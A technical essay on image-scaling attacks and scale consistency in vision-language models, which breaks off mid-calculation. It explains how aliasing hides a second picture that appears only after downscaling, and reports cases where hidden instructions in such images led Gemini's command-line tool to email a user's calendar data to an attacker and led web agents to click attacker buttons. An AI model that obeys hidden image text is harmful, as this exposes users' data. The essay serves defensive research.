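Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the image-scaling attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They made a 672-by-224-pixel picture that looks like a sheep. An image classifier needed a 224-by-224-pixel input, so its software shrank the picture to a third of its width. The shrunken picture showed a wolf, and the classifier labeled it "White Wolf". That label was correct for the image it received, so a better classifier would have given the same answer.

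Most of an image's pixels can have no effect on its shrunken version. When the width shrinks to a third, each output pixel lines up exactly with one input pixel in every three. If the software hasn't stretched the bilinear kernel, that pixel gets all the weight and its neighbours get none. The other two columns in every three can then show a sheep without affecting the shrunken image.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) worked out the general rule and described the effect as "targeted aliasing". If software shrinks each side of an image by a factor β, using a kernel σ input pixels wide, the share of pixels that affect the shrunken image is at most σ²/β². For a factor of 4, the limit is one pixel in 16 with a kernel one pixel wide, a quarter of them with a kernel two pixels wide, and all of them with a kernel four pixels wide. The trick is still possible with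 a wide kernel, but the maker has to alter pixels all over the image, which makes the second picture visible at full size.

Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 people could notice the embedded picture. Most participants missed it once the shrink factor exceeded 5 if the resizing library used fixed-width kernels, but participants always noticed it if the library widened its bilinear and bicubic kernels.

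The attack also worked on commercial services whose resizing methods were secret. Xiao and colleagues embedded the same picture of a sheep in 935 pictures of other things and sent them to four cloud services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every picture, and Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60 percent of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. But the attack fails if the original is only slightly larger than the reduced copy, because resizing then discards too little of the image, and embedding a dark picture in a white one leaves visible dots.

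### Instructions that appear in the reduced copy

In this early work the harm was a wrong label, and *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao et al., 2021) still described it that way. The harm can be greater with vision-language models because they read text in images and may act on it. Text that a model follows as if the user had written it is called a prompt injection.

In August 2025 Trail of Bits showed that aliasing, which can make new content appear when an image is shrunk, lets an attacker pass hidden instructions to products in everyday use. The main demonstration used Google's Gemini command-line tool, connected to Zapier, a service that lets software act in other apps. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. The reduced copy contained instructions, and the model followed them by emailing the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The tool has no preview, so the user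 could not see the reduced copy. Similar images worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

The calendar theft depended on both the resizing flaw and the Zapier connection's default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. The hidden text would have done much less harm if the tool had asked first. Trail of Bits argues that text in an image should never be able to trigger a sensitive action without confirmation.

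The researchers also had to work out each product's resizing method before attacking it. An image built for one method and size will probably fail if the provider changes either. But keeping the method secret is a poor defence, since Xiao and colleagues needed at most 150 test pictures to identify a cloud service's method.

Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible but published no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably it worked. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report a success rate of 84.5 percent, but they kept adjusting their images in response to the target model's answers.

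### Pictures that change with distance

Masked images come from research on human sight. *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. One hybrid looks like a tiger up close and a cheetah from a few metres away, because at a distance the eye can't resolve the fine lines and sees only the coarse picture. Shrinking the image has much the same effect.

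The coarse picture is still visible up close, but viewers take it for something else. In a hybrid of a bicycle and a motorcycle, for example, the motorcycle looks like shadows. Oliva and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that varied how long people saw a hybrid. People who saw it for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, while at 150 milliseconds they named the detailed one first. They didn't realise that the hybrid contained two pictures.

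The sampling theorem gives a rough idea of how small a copy has to be for the hidden letters to show. A copy 64 pixels wide can hold patterns that repeat up to about 32 times across the picture, and one 336 pixels wide can hold up to about 168 repeats. Large letters are coarse enough to remain in both copies, but much of the fine texture that masks them remains only in the larger one.

Content can also disappear as an image shrinks. Oliva and colleagues used fine detail to make text that people could read from less than a metre away but not from two metres. A user could read such text on the screen while the model received a shrunken copy without it.

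People and current models disagree about hybrids even at the same size. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, made 1,680 hybrids of everyday objects, each 448 pixels square, a size that all the tested models accept without shrinking. Asked which option best described the image, people chose the object in the coarse picture 79.5 percent of the time. No model exceeded 61.0 percent, and Gemma-4-12B chose it 44.1 percent of the time.

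Prompts that directed four of the models to the coarse picture raised the figure to only 56.5 to 67.5 percent. Gavrikov and colleagues then trained a few extra vectors and added them to the vision encoder's input, which raised the figure to about 99 percent in the two models they tried. The coarse picture evidently reaches the encoder even when the model answers from the detail.

The human figure is less reliable than it seems, because people's answers to a hybrid image also depend on how large it appears. Gavrikov and colleagues note that when people prefer the coarse picture, they are usually looking from far away or at a small image.

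### Shrinking an image to find what it hides

If fine detail masks the second picture, removing the detail should help a model see it. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested this on HC-Bench, which has 112 generated scenes between 512 and 1,440 pixels in size. Half contain a hidden word, in Latin or another script, and the other half contain a hidden object such as a face or an animal.

At full size, 11 models recognised between 0 and 5.4 percent of the hidden content. Telling them to zoom or adjust the contrast made almost no difference. Even when the researchers named the hidden content and asked whether it was there, no model got more than 10.7 percent of either type right. The researchers then shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels. These are the results for seven of the models, in percent:

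| Model | Hidden text, original | Hidden text, shrunk | Hidden objects, original | Hidden objects, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 98.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 98.2 | 5.4 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0 | 92.9 | 0 | 94.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 0 | 94.6 | 0 | 91.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 91.1 | 0 | 98.2 |

The effect is huge, but the headline claim of more than 99 percent is too high, since the average over all 11 models is about 97.6 percent. The test also can't detect whether a model tends to say yes to blurry pictures. Every image in the set has hidden content, and when a model failed the direct question, the researchers followed up with a hint that named the answer, so a model with that tendency would score well.

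Shrinking doesn't help every model. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a much smaller model, on the same benchmark. The model recognised 17.0 percent of the hidden content in the originals and only 2.7 percent in copies shrunk to 64 pixels on the longer edge. When the researchers asked about seven differently processed views of each image, the figure rose to 98.2 percent, although seven views probably also gave the model more chances to be right.

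Li, Cai and Wang blame redundant visual tokens for the failures at full size. They counted about 1,000 near-identical tokens for large images and about 10 for shrunken ones. But in many models a shrunken image has far fewer tokens overall, so the count would fall whether or not redundancy causes the failures.

LLaVA-1.5 offers a cleaner comparison because its token count never changes. It also went from 0 to more than 90 percent, which can be explained by the loss of fine detail but not by fewer tokens. LLaVA-1.5 had already shrunk the originals to 336 pixels and found nothing in them, so shrinking an image to that size isn't enough to reveal this kind of content.

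The practical worry here is that a person sees something the model misses, the reverse of the Trail of Bits attack. According to *ControlTrace* (2026), moderation systems in an earlier study failed to detect hateful content hidden this way. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) studies text that people can read by squinting, and its test set includes failures from deployed systems.

### Hidden text at 64 pixels

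In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a masked image could carry an instruction. They combined 30 short commands with 10 richly textured scenes to make 300 images, each 512 pixels square. They asked four closed models to describe each image and any text in it, at full size and again after shrinking. An image counted as a success only if the model reported the command in the smaller copy but not at full size.

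| Size of the copy | Shrink factor | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5 | 5.60% |

At 64 pixels the four models recovered similar shares of the commands, from 54.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.7 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus. At 128 pixels Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recovered 30.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash only 7.0 percent. The images rely on masking rather than aliasing, since the attack worked about as well after area averaging in a separate defence experiment.

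Some of the 5.60 percent at 336 pixels may be noise, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues don't report how often answers changed when a model received the same 512-pixel image twice.

The low figures for larger copies may understate what is possible, because the researchers trained their image generator on examples that had worked at 64 pixels. Images designed for 224 pixels might do better at that size. Larger copies still make the task harder, because going from 512 to 336 pixels removes only the very finest texture, and that texture alone would have to do the masking.

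### Would an agent obey?

The same team put the images on a web page and gave the page to two agents, which are models that can click and type. The page also had ordinary buttons and buttons that stood for an attacker's goals.

| Agent | Condition | Reported the hidden command | Took a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Baseline | 37.33% | 2.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | New images | 67.67% | 4.00% |
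| GPT-4o | Baseline | 12.67% | 1.67% |
| GPT-4o | New images | 30.33% | 3.67% |

If each agent saw all 300 images, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, increases small enough that they could be chance. The rise in reported commands is much too large to be chance, so the agents often noticed the text but mostly did nothing harmful in response.

Even 4 percent probably overstates the risk from this kind of image in normal browsing, because the task told the agents to look for hidden text and then use the controls on the page. That instruction may also explain why Gemini 3 Flash reported the text in two-thirds of cases, even though the page displayed each image at its full 512 pixels, where the text should have been hard to find. Another possible explanation is that the agent's software shrank the screenshot, and the experiment doesn't distinguish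 between the two.

### How much shrinking happens in ordinary use?

Zhao, Ji and colleagues call the 64-pixel copy a stress test, and most users will never send a model an image that small. Under Claude's standard-tier rules, a 1,920-pixel screenshot shrinks by a factor of 1.3 and a 4,000 × 3,000-pixel phone photo by about 3.2, to roughly 1,270 × 950. People who send their own photos and screenshots have little reason to worry that a second message will appear when the images are shrunk.

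The risk comes from images supplied by strangers, such as those on web pages or in emails. An attacker can choose an image's size, and software with a size limit shrinks larger images by a larger factor. Whether an aliasing image changes as intended depends almost entirely on that factor and the resampling kernel. At a factor of 3.2, a bilinear kernel of fixed width would use at most about 40 percent of the pixels, whereas one stretched to match the factor would use them all. Without knowing the kernel, outsiders can't tell how exposed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are.

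Every masked image in the 300-image test started at 512 pixels, so the smallest copies also had the largest shrink factor, and the results don't separate the effects of the two. Zhao, Ji and colleagues didn't test an important case, a large image whose reduced copy still has plenty of room for legible text. For example, a 4,000-pixel image that software reduces to 500 pixels also shrinks by a factor of eight.

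## What exactly should stay the same when an image is resampled?

A requirement for scale consistency must specify which copies of an image it covers and which differences between answers count as failures. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives a general template in which a model fails on an input if there is a second input that is allowed, is close enough to the first, and changes the model's behaviour by more than a set limit.

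The declared resampling set specifies which copies of an image are allowed by listing the sizes, kernels and software libraries over which the requirement is meant to hold, for example every bicubic reduction to between 500 and 2,000 pixels wide. Deciding which changes in the answer matter is much harder. The candidate rules below range from requiring identical answers to banning text that only the model can see.

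### Identical answers

Let f(x, q) be the model's answer to question q about image x, and let R be the declared resampling set. Strict invariance requires

f(T(x), q) = f(x, q) for every image x, every question q and every resampling T in R.

The formula requires that no resampling in the set R change any answer, though "2" and "two" count as the same. It adapts global robustness, which *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) describes as requiring the same output for any two inputs within a fixed distance of each other. R replaces the distance here because copies of different sizes can't be compared pixel by pixel.

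Schild and de Melo also require their transformations to be "semantics-preserving", meaning they leave the content relevant to the question unaltered. Enlarging a picture meets this condition. Shrinking it may remove relevant content, and we want to find out whether it has.

Models can fail strict invariance even when the image stays the same. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked seven models to read random five-character codes printed on plain backgrounds. They sent a tenth of the images twice, and between 84 and 100 percent of the repeated readings matched. A small tolerance would take care of that. It would not fix a more basic problem, which takes three lines to state:

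1. Suppose images x₀ and x₁ have different correct answers to the same question, and a resampling T in R turns both into the same pixels, so T(x₀) = T(x₁).
2. The model then receives identical input, so f(T(x₀), q) = f(T(x₁), q).
3. Strict invariance forces f(x₀, q) = f(x₁, q), so the model must be wrong about at least one of the full-size images.

The forced error occurs at full size, where the model had all the detail it needed. For example, box averaging turns the black and white rows from earlier into the same grey, so a strictly invariant model asked whether a row starts with black must get one of them wrong, even when the first pixel is in its input. The argument mostly doesn't apply when R contains only enlargements, because different pictures normally stay different when enlarged.

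Image classifiers have the same problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that networks can be too insensitive to changes that matter as well as too sensitive to changes that don't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee. For 87 percent of test images, the classifier gave the correct label, and that label was certain not to change as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a change of that size can turn one digit into another. When the researchers altered digits by hand within the limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers on only 12 percent of the results, because the guarantee kept the original label in place even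 when the digit had changed.

### Pairs that a real system cannot tell apart

There are more possible large images than small ones, so any shrinking must turn some different large images into the same small one. Less obviously, real software does this to images with different correct answers. In September 2026, Cakiroglu and colleagues showed how to construct such images and how to prove that a given model can't tell them apart.

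Their method relies on kernel weights being stored as whole numbers, as they are in much resizing software. The arithmetic is therefore exact until the final rounding, and some patterns of brighter and darker pixels cancel out completely. With box averaging, for example, adding 1 to one pixel of a pair and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the average unchanged.

The pattern for halving an image with a stretched bicubic kernel is 1, −3, 3, −1. The kernel's eight weights are −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, each divided by 256. If we add the pattern to four neighbouring pixels, the output pixel centred on them changes by

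(29 × 1) + (111 × −3) + (111 × 3) + (29 × −1) = 0,

before the division by 256. The changes also cancel in the neighbouring output pixels. For the next one along, the sum is −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0.

The pattern, when multiplied by 20, changes pixels by up to 60 of the 255 brightness levels, which people can see. The researchers used it to draw two bands on one copy of a picture and three on another. Resizing removes every band, so the model receives the same background picture both times. The researchers call the two images a certified pair once they have confirmed that everything the software passes to the model is bit-for-bit identical.

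Under their theorem, a model must give both members of a certified pair the same probability of each answer. If it has to accept or reject the claim that there are three bands, its average accuracy over the pair is exactly one half. Neither more reasoning nor another look at the same reduced copy can improve that accuracy.

Cancelling patterns exist for every downscaler of this type, but they don't always fit into an image. For halving with Lanczos, any such pattern away from the image's edges needs a change of at least 63,150 brightness levels. Cakiroglu and colleagues audited 20 bicubic configurations, each with the resizing method of a released model and a stated input and output size. Four of them used sizes that differ from the model's default behaviour. They constructed colliding pairs for 17 configurations, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor. The other three shrink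 it by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5. These three may still have collisions, because the audit covers only patterns that cancel exactly on any background, and rounding could merge particular images.

The researchers then ran 18 pairs through real models, eight through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ten through LLaVA-1.5-7B. The raw scores behind the model's decision were identical within every pair. They differed within all 18 control pairs, which used similar patterns that don't cancel.

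Such pairs are unlikely to occur by accident. None of 200 benchmark images had an original size that the tested software would shrink by a whole-number factor. After the researchers resized the images to make the method work, only eight produced pairs with clearly legible marks. But strict invariance allows no exceptions, so one pair is enough to rule it out for any model that is supposed to answer correctly at full size.

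### Nearly the same answer, for most images

A looser requirement allows small differences and a few failures. Mangal and colleagues proposed one called "probabilistic robustness", which requires two similar inputs from ordinary use to produce similar outputs with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

Their definition can be adapted to resampling. Let P(x) be the probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer about image x, and let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference between two sets of probabilities for any group of answers. The requirement becomes

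Pr[ d(P(x), P(T(x))) ≤ τ ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the images and questions come from ordinary use and T comes from R. With τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, no answer's probability may change by more than five percentage points in 98 percent of cases.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) suggests a way to allow for a model's ordinary instability. Its "prediction-preservation" requirement says that a classifier's labels must stay the same as often across the full range of permitted image changes as they do under the smallest ones. The paper also defines "correctness-preservation", which compares accuracy before and after the change and so needs the correct labels.

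Some changes in an answer matter much more than others. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham et al., 2019) assigns a severity, d(i, j), to answering j when the truth is i, and requires the expected severity, Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j | x), to stay below a limit. Confusing a hamster with a mouse could have a low severity, for instance, because both are small mammals. On a similar scale, misreading a speed limit of 50 as 80 could be more severe than leaving out "km/h".

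This requirement is useless against an attacker because it only has to hold "for most images". An image that can be used to steal a user's calendar data may be one in a billion among ordinary images, but an attacker will deliberately send it. Mangal and colleagues intended their definition for settings without an adversary.

Tolerances also add up. Suppose a phone, a chat app, a web service and the model's own software each resize a photo, and each step changes the answer probabilities by at most τ. By the triangle inequality, the total change can be as large as 4τ. With τ = 0.05, the probability of answering "stop" could fall from 0.60 to 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and then 0.40. Every step is within tolerance, but if there are only two possible answers, the model now favours the other one.

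The permitted failures add up too. If each resize exceeds the tolerance for at most 2 percent of the images that reach it, as many as 8 percent could fail somewhere in a chain of four resizes. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes an attack that relies on extra resizing to change a model's answers. To find the model's hidden input size, the attacker resizes images to several candidate sizes and picks the one that changes the answers least, assuming that a wrong guess adds a resampling step. The simplest safeguard against accumulated errors is to include whole chains of resizes in R and compare the last copy directly with the original.

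### A road sign at three sizes

Suppose a photo 1,600 pixels wide shows a speed-limit sign to the right of a road, with the number 50 in digits 32 pixels tall. In a copy 200 pixels wide the digits are 4 pixels tall, and in a copy 100 pixels wide they are 2.

In Vohra and Xu's tests, the seven models needed capital letters about 4 to 6 pixels tall to read half the codes on images small enough to avoid heavy shrinking. No model read any codes once the letters were less than half the height that model needed to read half of them. Photographed signs differ from printed codes, but digits 4 pixels tall are probably near the limit and digits 2 pixels tall are well below it.

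A good model should therefore become less sure of "50" as the photo shrinks. Any tight tolerance would count this as a failure, so a better requirement would allow an answer to lose detail. We can treat each answer as the set of situations it allows. "The limit is 50" allows only one speed limit, "a two-digit limit" allows several, and "I can't tell" allows them all. If S(a) is the set that answer a allows, and T(x) is a smaller copy of x, the requirement is

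S(f(x, q)) ⊆ S(f(T(x), q)).

The answer about the smaller copy can be vaguer than the answer about the larger copy, but it must allow everything that the larger copy's answer allows.

| Width of copy | Height of digits | Is the sign left or right of the road? | What is the speed limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 pixels | 32 pixels | Right | 50 |
| 200 pixels | 4 pixels | Right | 50, "a two-digit limit" or "I can't tell" |
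| 100 pixels | 2 pixels | Right | "A speed limit, but I can't read it" or "I can't tell" |

Answering "80" for either of the smaller copies breaks the rule. The rule combines ideas from papers that don't state it. Tramèr and colleagues include a label for pictures that people consider impossible to classify, and Qin and colleagues use a hierarchy of labels from general to specific.

This rule holds across a chain of resizes, whereas small differences within a tolerance can add up. If "50" becomes "a two-digit limit" and then "I can't tell", the last answer is still compatible with the first. Requiring only that neighbouring answers be compatible isn't enough, because "50" is compatible with "a speed limit", which is compatible with "80", even though "50" and "80" contradict each other.

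The rule needs a second part, because a model that always replies "I can't tell" would satisfy it. When the smaller copy keeps the necessary detail, the answer must stay as specific as it was for the larger copy. "I can't tell" should therefore count as a failure on the left-or-right question at all three sizes.

Neither part rules out lucky guesses. A model that answers "50" for the smallest copy passes, even though it is probably relying on how common that limit is. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models often answer this way. The study blurred images in seven steps, and many answers stayed the same throughout, even when object outlines were no longer distinct. The strongest blur cut LLaVA-7B's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points and Qwen-7B's by 28.4, and LLaVA also kept more of its original answers. A model can therefore look more consistent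 because it uses less of the image.

Certified pairs are no longer impossible, since "I can't tell how many bands there are" is compatible with both two and three. But the reduced picture shows only a clean background, so the natural answer is "none", which contradicts both. The same problem arises with the 30 stripes that turned into 15. To answer safely, a model would need information about how much its copy had shrunk and which details could have disappeared.

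Current models follow the rule some of the time. Vohra and Xu gave models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos, with "not enough detail to tell" as one of the options. They then selected the questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right when it also received enlarged tiles cut from the original. Two Claude and two Gemini models said they couldn't tell in 49 to 57 percent of these cases and gave a wrong answer in the rest. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 made up 43 to 48 percent of the cases for Gemini, which was all of its wrong answers, and 5 to 9 percent for Claude. The selection leaves out every question that a model got right from the whole photo, so these percentages aren't overall failure rates.

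Older models also mixed acceptable and unacceptable answers. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), Claude correctly named a bridge in Kyoto in a sharp photo, but placed a blurred version at Lake Como in Italy with 75 percent confidence. The paper criticises Claude for giving "more and more general answers instead of refusing" as the blur increased. Under the rule above, the general answers are acceptable and only the Lake Como answer is a failure.

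### Who decides what detail an answer needs?

Hu and colleagues propose that a change to an image shouldn't affect a machine's decision if it doesn't affect a person's. About 2,000 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers found the point, on a scale from 0 (no harmful visible change) to 1, at which people began to do worse.

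These limits depend heavily on the task and the pictures. For JPEG compression the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet photos and 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. People looking for cars tolerated almost any amount of defocus blur (0.98), but they would surely tolerate far less if they had to read a number plate. Resizing wasn't among the eight changes, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with resized pictures and many kinds of question.

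We probably can't find a formula that measures how much detail survives resampling for every task. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure of similarity that always agrees with the correct labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, we could label any new picture by finding the most similar picture with a known label.

Simple size limits work for text but less well for other visual content. Vohra and Xu assumed the important detail was 16 pixels tall and checked whether it would still be readable after a service shrank the photo. For Claude and Gemini, the whole photo passed this check for at least 96 percent of questions, but accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles. In the one benchmark that marks its targets, the typical object was 36 pixels across, and tiles still raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Detail lost in shrinking explains only part of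 this gap, because tiles also helped Claude with photos it received at full size.

Models are bad at predicting how much resolution they need. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested how well 27 open models could predict the accuracy they would lose as images shrank to as little as 1/32 of their original width and height. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other models predicted its loss better than its own estimate did.

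Some models do better once they have tried to answer. In Vohra and Xu's lost-detail cases, Claude either said it couldn't tell or gave a confidence below 70 at least 91 percent of the time. Gemini did so only 52 to 57 percent of the time, so a requirement can't generally leave the decision to the model. Its writers will probably have to set a limit for each type of question, such as a minimum letter height for reading, and test it on people.

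### Which view is the reference?

The rule for the road sign uses the more detailed copy as its reference. *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance* (2026) makes the same choice for a system that matches written descriptions to pictures of people. The choice makes sense when software made the small copy from the large one, because shrinking can't add real information about the scene.

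A copy with more pixels doesn't always contain more detail, though. When Schild and de Melo enlarged images, several models improved at 1.5 times the original size before getting worse, while others got worse immediately. The reference should therefore be the original picture, even if a larger copy exists.

The model's answer about the reference can also be wrong. In Vohra and Xu's tests, each model got between 8 and 37 questions right from the whole photo but wrong with tiles. If the answer from the closer, tiled view were the standard, these correct answers would count as inconsistent. An answer checked by a person is a better standard where one exists, especially because a model can make the same mistake at every size.

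Hybrid images are a harder case because both views contain something real. For the tiger that becomes a cheetah at a distance, "Which animal is this?" has no single correct answer. The best answer at full size would mention both animals, since the cheetah's coarse shapes are present in the large picture too. "Cheetah" would be incomplete for the small copy, but it wouldn't contradict the full-size answer. A moderation system that looks for hidden hateful pictures also needs the coarse content. An assistant that acts on a user's behalf has a stronger reason to limit itself to what the user can see.

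### Text that only the model can see

For hidden instructions, the natural reference is the presentation view. Zhao, Ji and colleagues looked for commands that a model reports only from the reduced copy, and turning their criterion around gives a requirement. If W(v) is the text that a reader can recover from view v, then

W(model view) ⊆ W(presentation view).

The model's copy of an image may contain less text than the user's, but no new text. Zhao, Ji and colleagues use nearly the same rule in a detector called ScaleGuard, which rejects an image if smaller views consistently show text that is absent from the large view.

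The road-sign rule already forbids new text when the user asks "What does this image say?" But a user may ask only about the weather in a photo that contains a hidden command to send an email. The ban on new text therefore has to cover everything the model recovers from the image, whatever the user asked.

Whether a model or a person reads the image also matters. Zhao, Ji and colleagues judge both views by the model's replies and make no claim about what people can see. Faint text that a model reads at both sizes would pass their test even if no person could see it. A person should judge the presentation view to protect users, though that makes testing slower and more expensive.

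The rule would forbid some useful behaviour if applied literally. If a chat app shows a receipt as a thumbnail and sends the model a larger copy, the model can read fine print that is illegible on the user's screen. Users often send a receipt for exactly this purpose. A sensible version of the rule would let the model report such text but require it to ask the user before following any instructions in it.

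## Can the axioms of scale-space theory supply the formal requirement?

The ban on new text in a smaller copy resembles an older requirement in computer vision. The researchers who developed scale spaces, which are families of ever smoother versions of an image, wanted to guarantee that the smoother versions would contain no structure missing from the sharper ones. They stated this and several other requirements as axioms, and proved that only one way of smoothing satisfies them all. If the same axioms held for a model's answers, developers could rely on a proof as well as tests with sample images.

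Taizo Iijima worked out the first version of scale-space theory in Japan in 1959, and Western researchers rediscovered it about two decades later, according to Shocher. *Generalized axiomatic scale-space theory* (Lindeberg, 2013) gives the rest of the history. Andrew Witkin coined the term "scale-space" in 1983, after noticing that Gaussian smoothing, a weighted average whose weights follow a bell curve, never adds peaks or dips to a one-dimensional signal. A year later, Jan Koenderink proved that if image smoothing creates no new structure and treats all positions and scales alike, it must follow the equation for how heat spreads. Lindeberg extended the theory to pixel grids in 1990 and restated Koenderink's condition in terms of bright and dark spots.

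### The five axioms

Let f be an image and T_s f the same image smoothed by an amount s. L(x; s) is the brightness of T_s f at position x.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | T_s(af + bg) = a T_s f + b T_s g | Smoothing a blend of two images gives the same blend of the two smoothed images |
| Shift invariance | T_s(shift f) = shift(T_s f) | It makes no difference whether the picture moves before or after smoothing |
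| Semigroup property | T_a T_b = T_(a+b) | Two smoothings in a row equal one larger smoothing |
| Scale invariance | Every kernel is a stretched copy of one shape | No size is special |
| Non-enhancement of local extrema | ∂L/∂s ≤ 0 at a local maximum, ≥ 0 at a local minimum | Peaks never get brighter and dips never get darker |

*Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2017) gives practical reasons for these axioms. The first stage of a vision system serves many later tasks, so it should make as few irreversible decisions as possible, and a linear stage makes few. The semigroup property means that whatever is true of the step from the original image to a smoothed copy is also true of the step from any smoothed copy to a coarser one. Scale invariance helps an observer recognise an object from different distances, and non-enhancement keeps smoothing from turning a speck of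 noise into a large structure.

### From the axioms to the Gaussian

A smoother that is linear and shift-invariant must be a convolution. It replaces each pixel with a copy of the same blob, called the kernel, scaled by the pixel's brightness, and adds the copies up.

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and the frequency ω of a wave measures how tightly its crests are packed. Convolution multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor ĝ(ω; s). Two smoothings in a row multiply their factors, so the semigroup property becomes

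ĝ(ω; a) × ĝ(ω; b) = ĝ(ω; a + b).

If the factor changes continuously with s, it has to be an exponential, ĝ(ω; s) = exp(−s ψ(ω)), where ψ(ω) is the rate at which waves of frequency ω fade.

Scale invariance then fixes the form of ψ. All the kernels have the same shape, so changing s must have the same effect as stretching the frequency axis. Only a power of frequency has this property, so ψ(ω) = c|ω|^p. Lindeberg (1997), in *Scale invariance*, credits this step to Florack, Pauwels and their colleagues, who also assumed that all directions in the image are equivalent.

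The power p is still open at this point. *A Multiple Parameter Linear Scale-Space for one dimensional Signal Classification* (2023) names two rivals to the Gaussian, the Cauchy kernel and the sinc function. The Cauchy kernel has p = 1, and the sinc function, an endless ripple, is what the family approaches as p grows without limit. Non-enhancement excludes both, along with every other value except p = 2:

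- If p is greater than 2, some of the kernel's weights are negative. The curvature of ĝ at zero frequency equals minus the kernel's variance, and for these values of p it is zero. A kernel with only positive weights and any width at all has a variance above zero. Negative weights make the brightness overshoot beside an edge.
- If p is less than 2, the kernel has such long tails that a dim peak can gain light from a much brighter area far away, and so get brighter.

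With p = 2, c = ½ and s = σ², the factor is exp(−σ²ω²/2), which belongs to the Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation σ. Smoothing then follows the diffusion equation,

∂L/∂s = ½ (∂²L/∂x² + ∂²L/∂y²),

so the change at each point depends only on its immediate surroundings. At a peak neither second derivative is positive, and the peak can't get brighter.

Under this equation, the variances of successive smoothings add. Smoothing with σ = 2 and then with σ = √5 multiplies each wave by exp(−4ω²/2) × exp(−5ω²/2) = exp(−9ω²/2), which is the same as smoothing once with σ = 3. Smoothing with σ = 2 and then with σ = 1 is equivalent to smoothing once with σ = √5, or about 2.24.

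This result can be derived from more than one set of assumptions. In *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, Lindeberg (2026) assumes linearity, shift invariance, the semigroup property, non-enhancement and some technical smoothness conditions, but not scale invariance. These assumptions still lead to a diffusion equation, but a more general one that allows stronger smoothing in one direction than another, so its kernels include elliptical Gaussians. Non-enhancement is therefore the main condition that singles out the Gaussian.

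### New peaks in two dimensions

Witkin's observation doesn't carry over to images. One counterexample is a bright dumbbell on a black background, with two discs of radius 10 pixels joined by a long bar one pixel wide. The brightness rises steadily from 100 at the left end to 110 at the right end, so the image has a single peak, at the far right. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 3 hardly changes the centres of the discs, but it spreads out the light of the thin bar, so the brightness in the middle drops from 105 to about 14 and the left disc becomes a second peak.

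Lindeberg (2013) notes that in two dimensions, every linear smoother that has any effect can create new peaks. The axiom for images therefore limits the brightness of peaks rather than their number. The dumbbell satisfies it because no existing peak got brighter.

The dumbbell example makes it difficult to apply the axioms to a model's answers. The smoothing satisfies every axiom, yet a model that counts one shape in the original image and two in the smoothed copy has described both correctly.

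### Do real resizers obey the axioms?

A scale space only smooths, whereas a resizer smooths and then samples on a new grid. Sampling alone weakens shift invariance. If a picture moves one pixel to the right before a resizer halves it, the small copy should move half a pixel. The grid can't represent that shift, so the pixel values change instead.

Ordinary bicubic resizing also breaks non-enhancement. When a fixed-width bicubic kernel halves a row, each output pixel lies midway between two input pixels, where the four weights are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. For input pixels of 0, 100, 100 and 100, the result is

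(−1 × 0 + 9 × 100 + 9 × 100 − 1 × 100) / 16 = 106.25.

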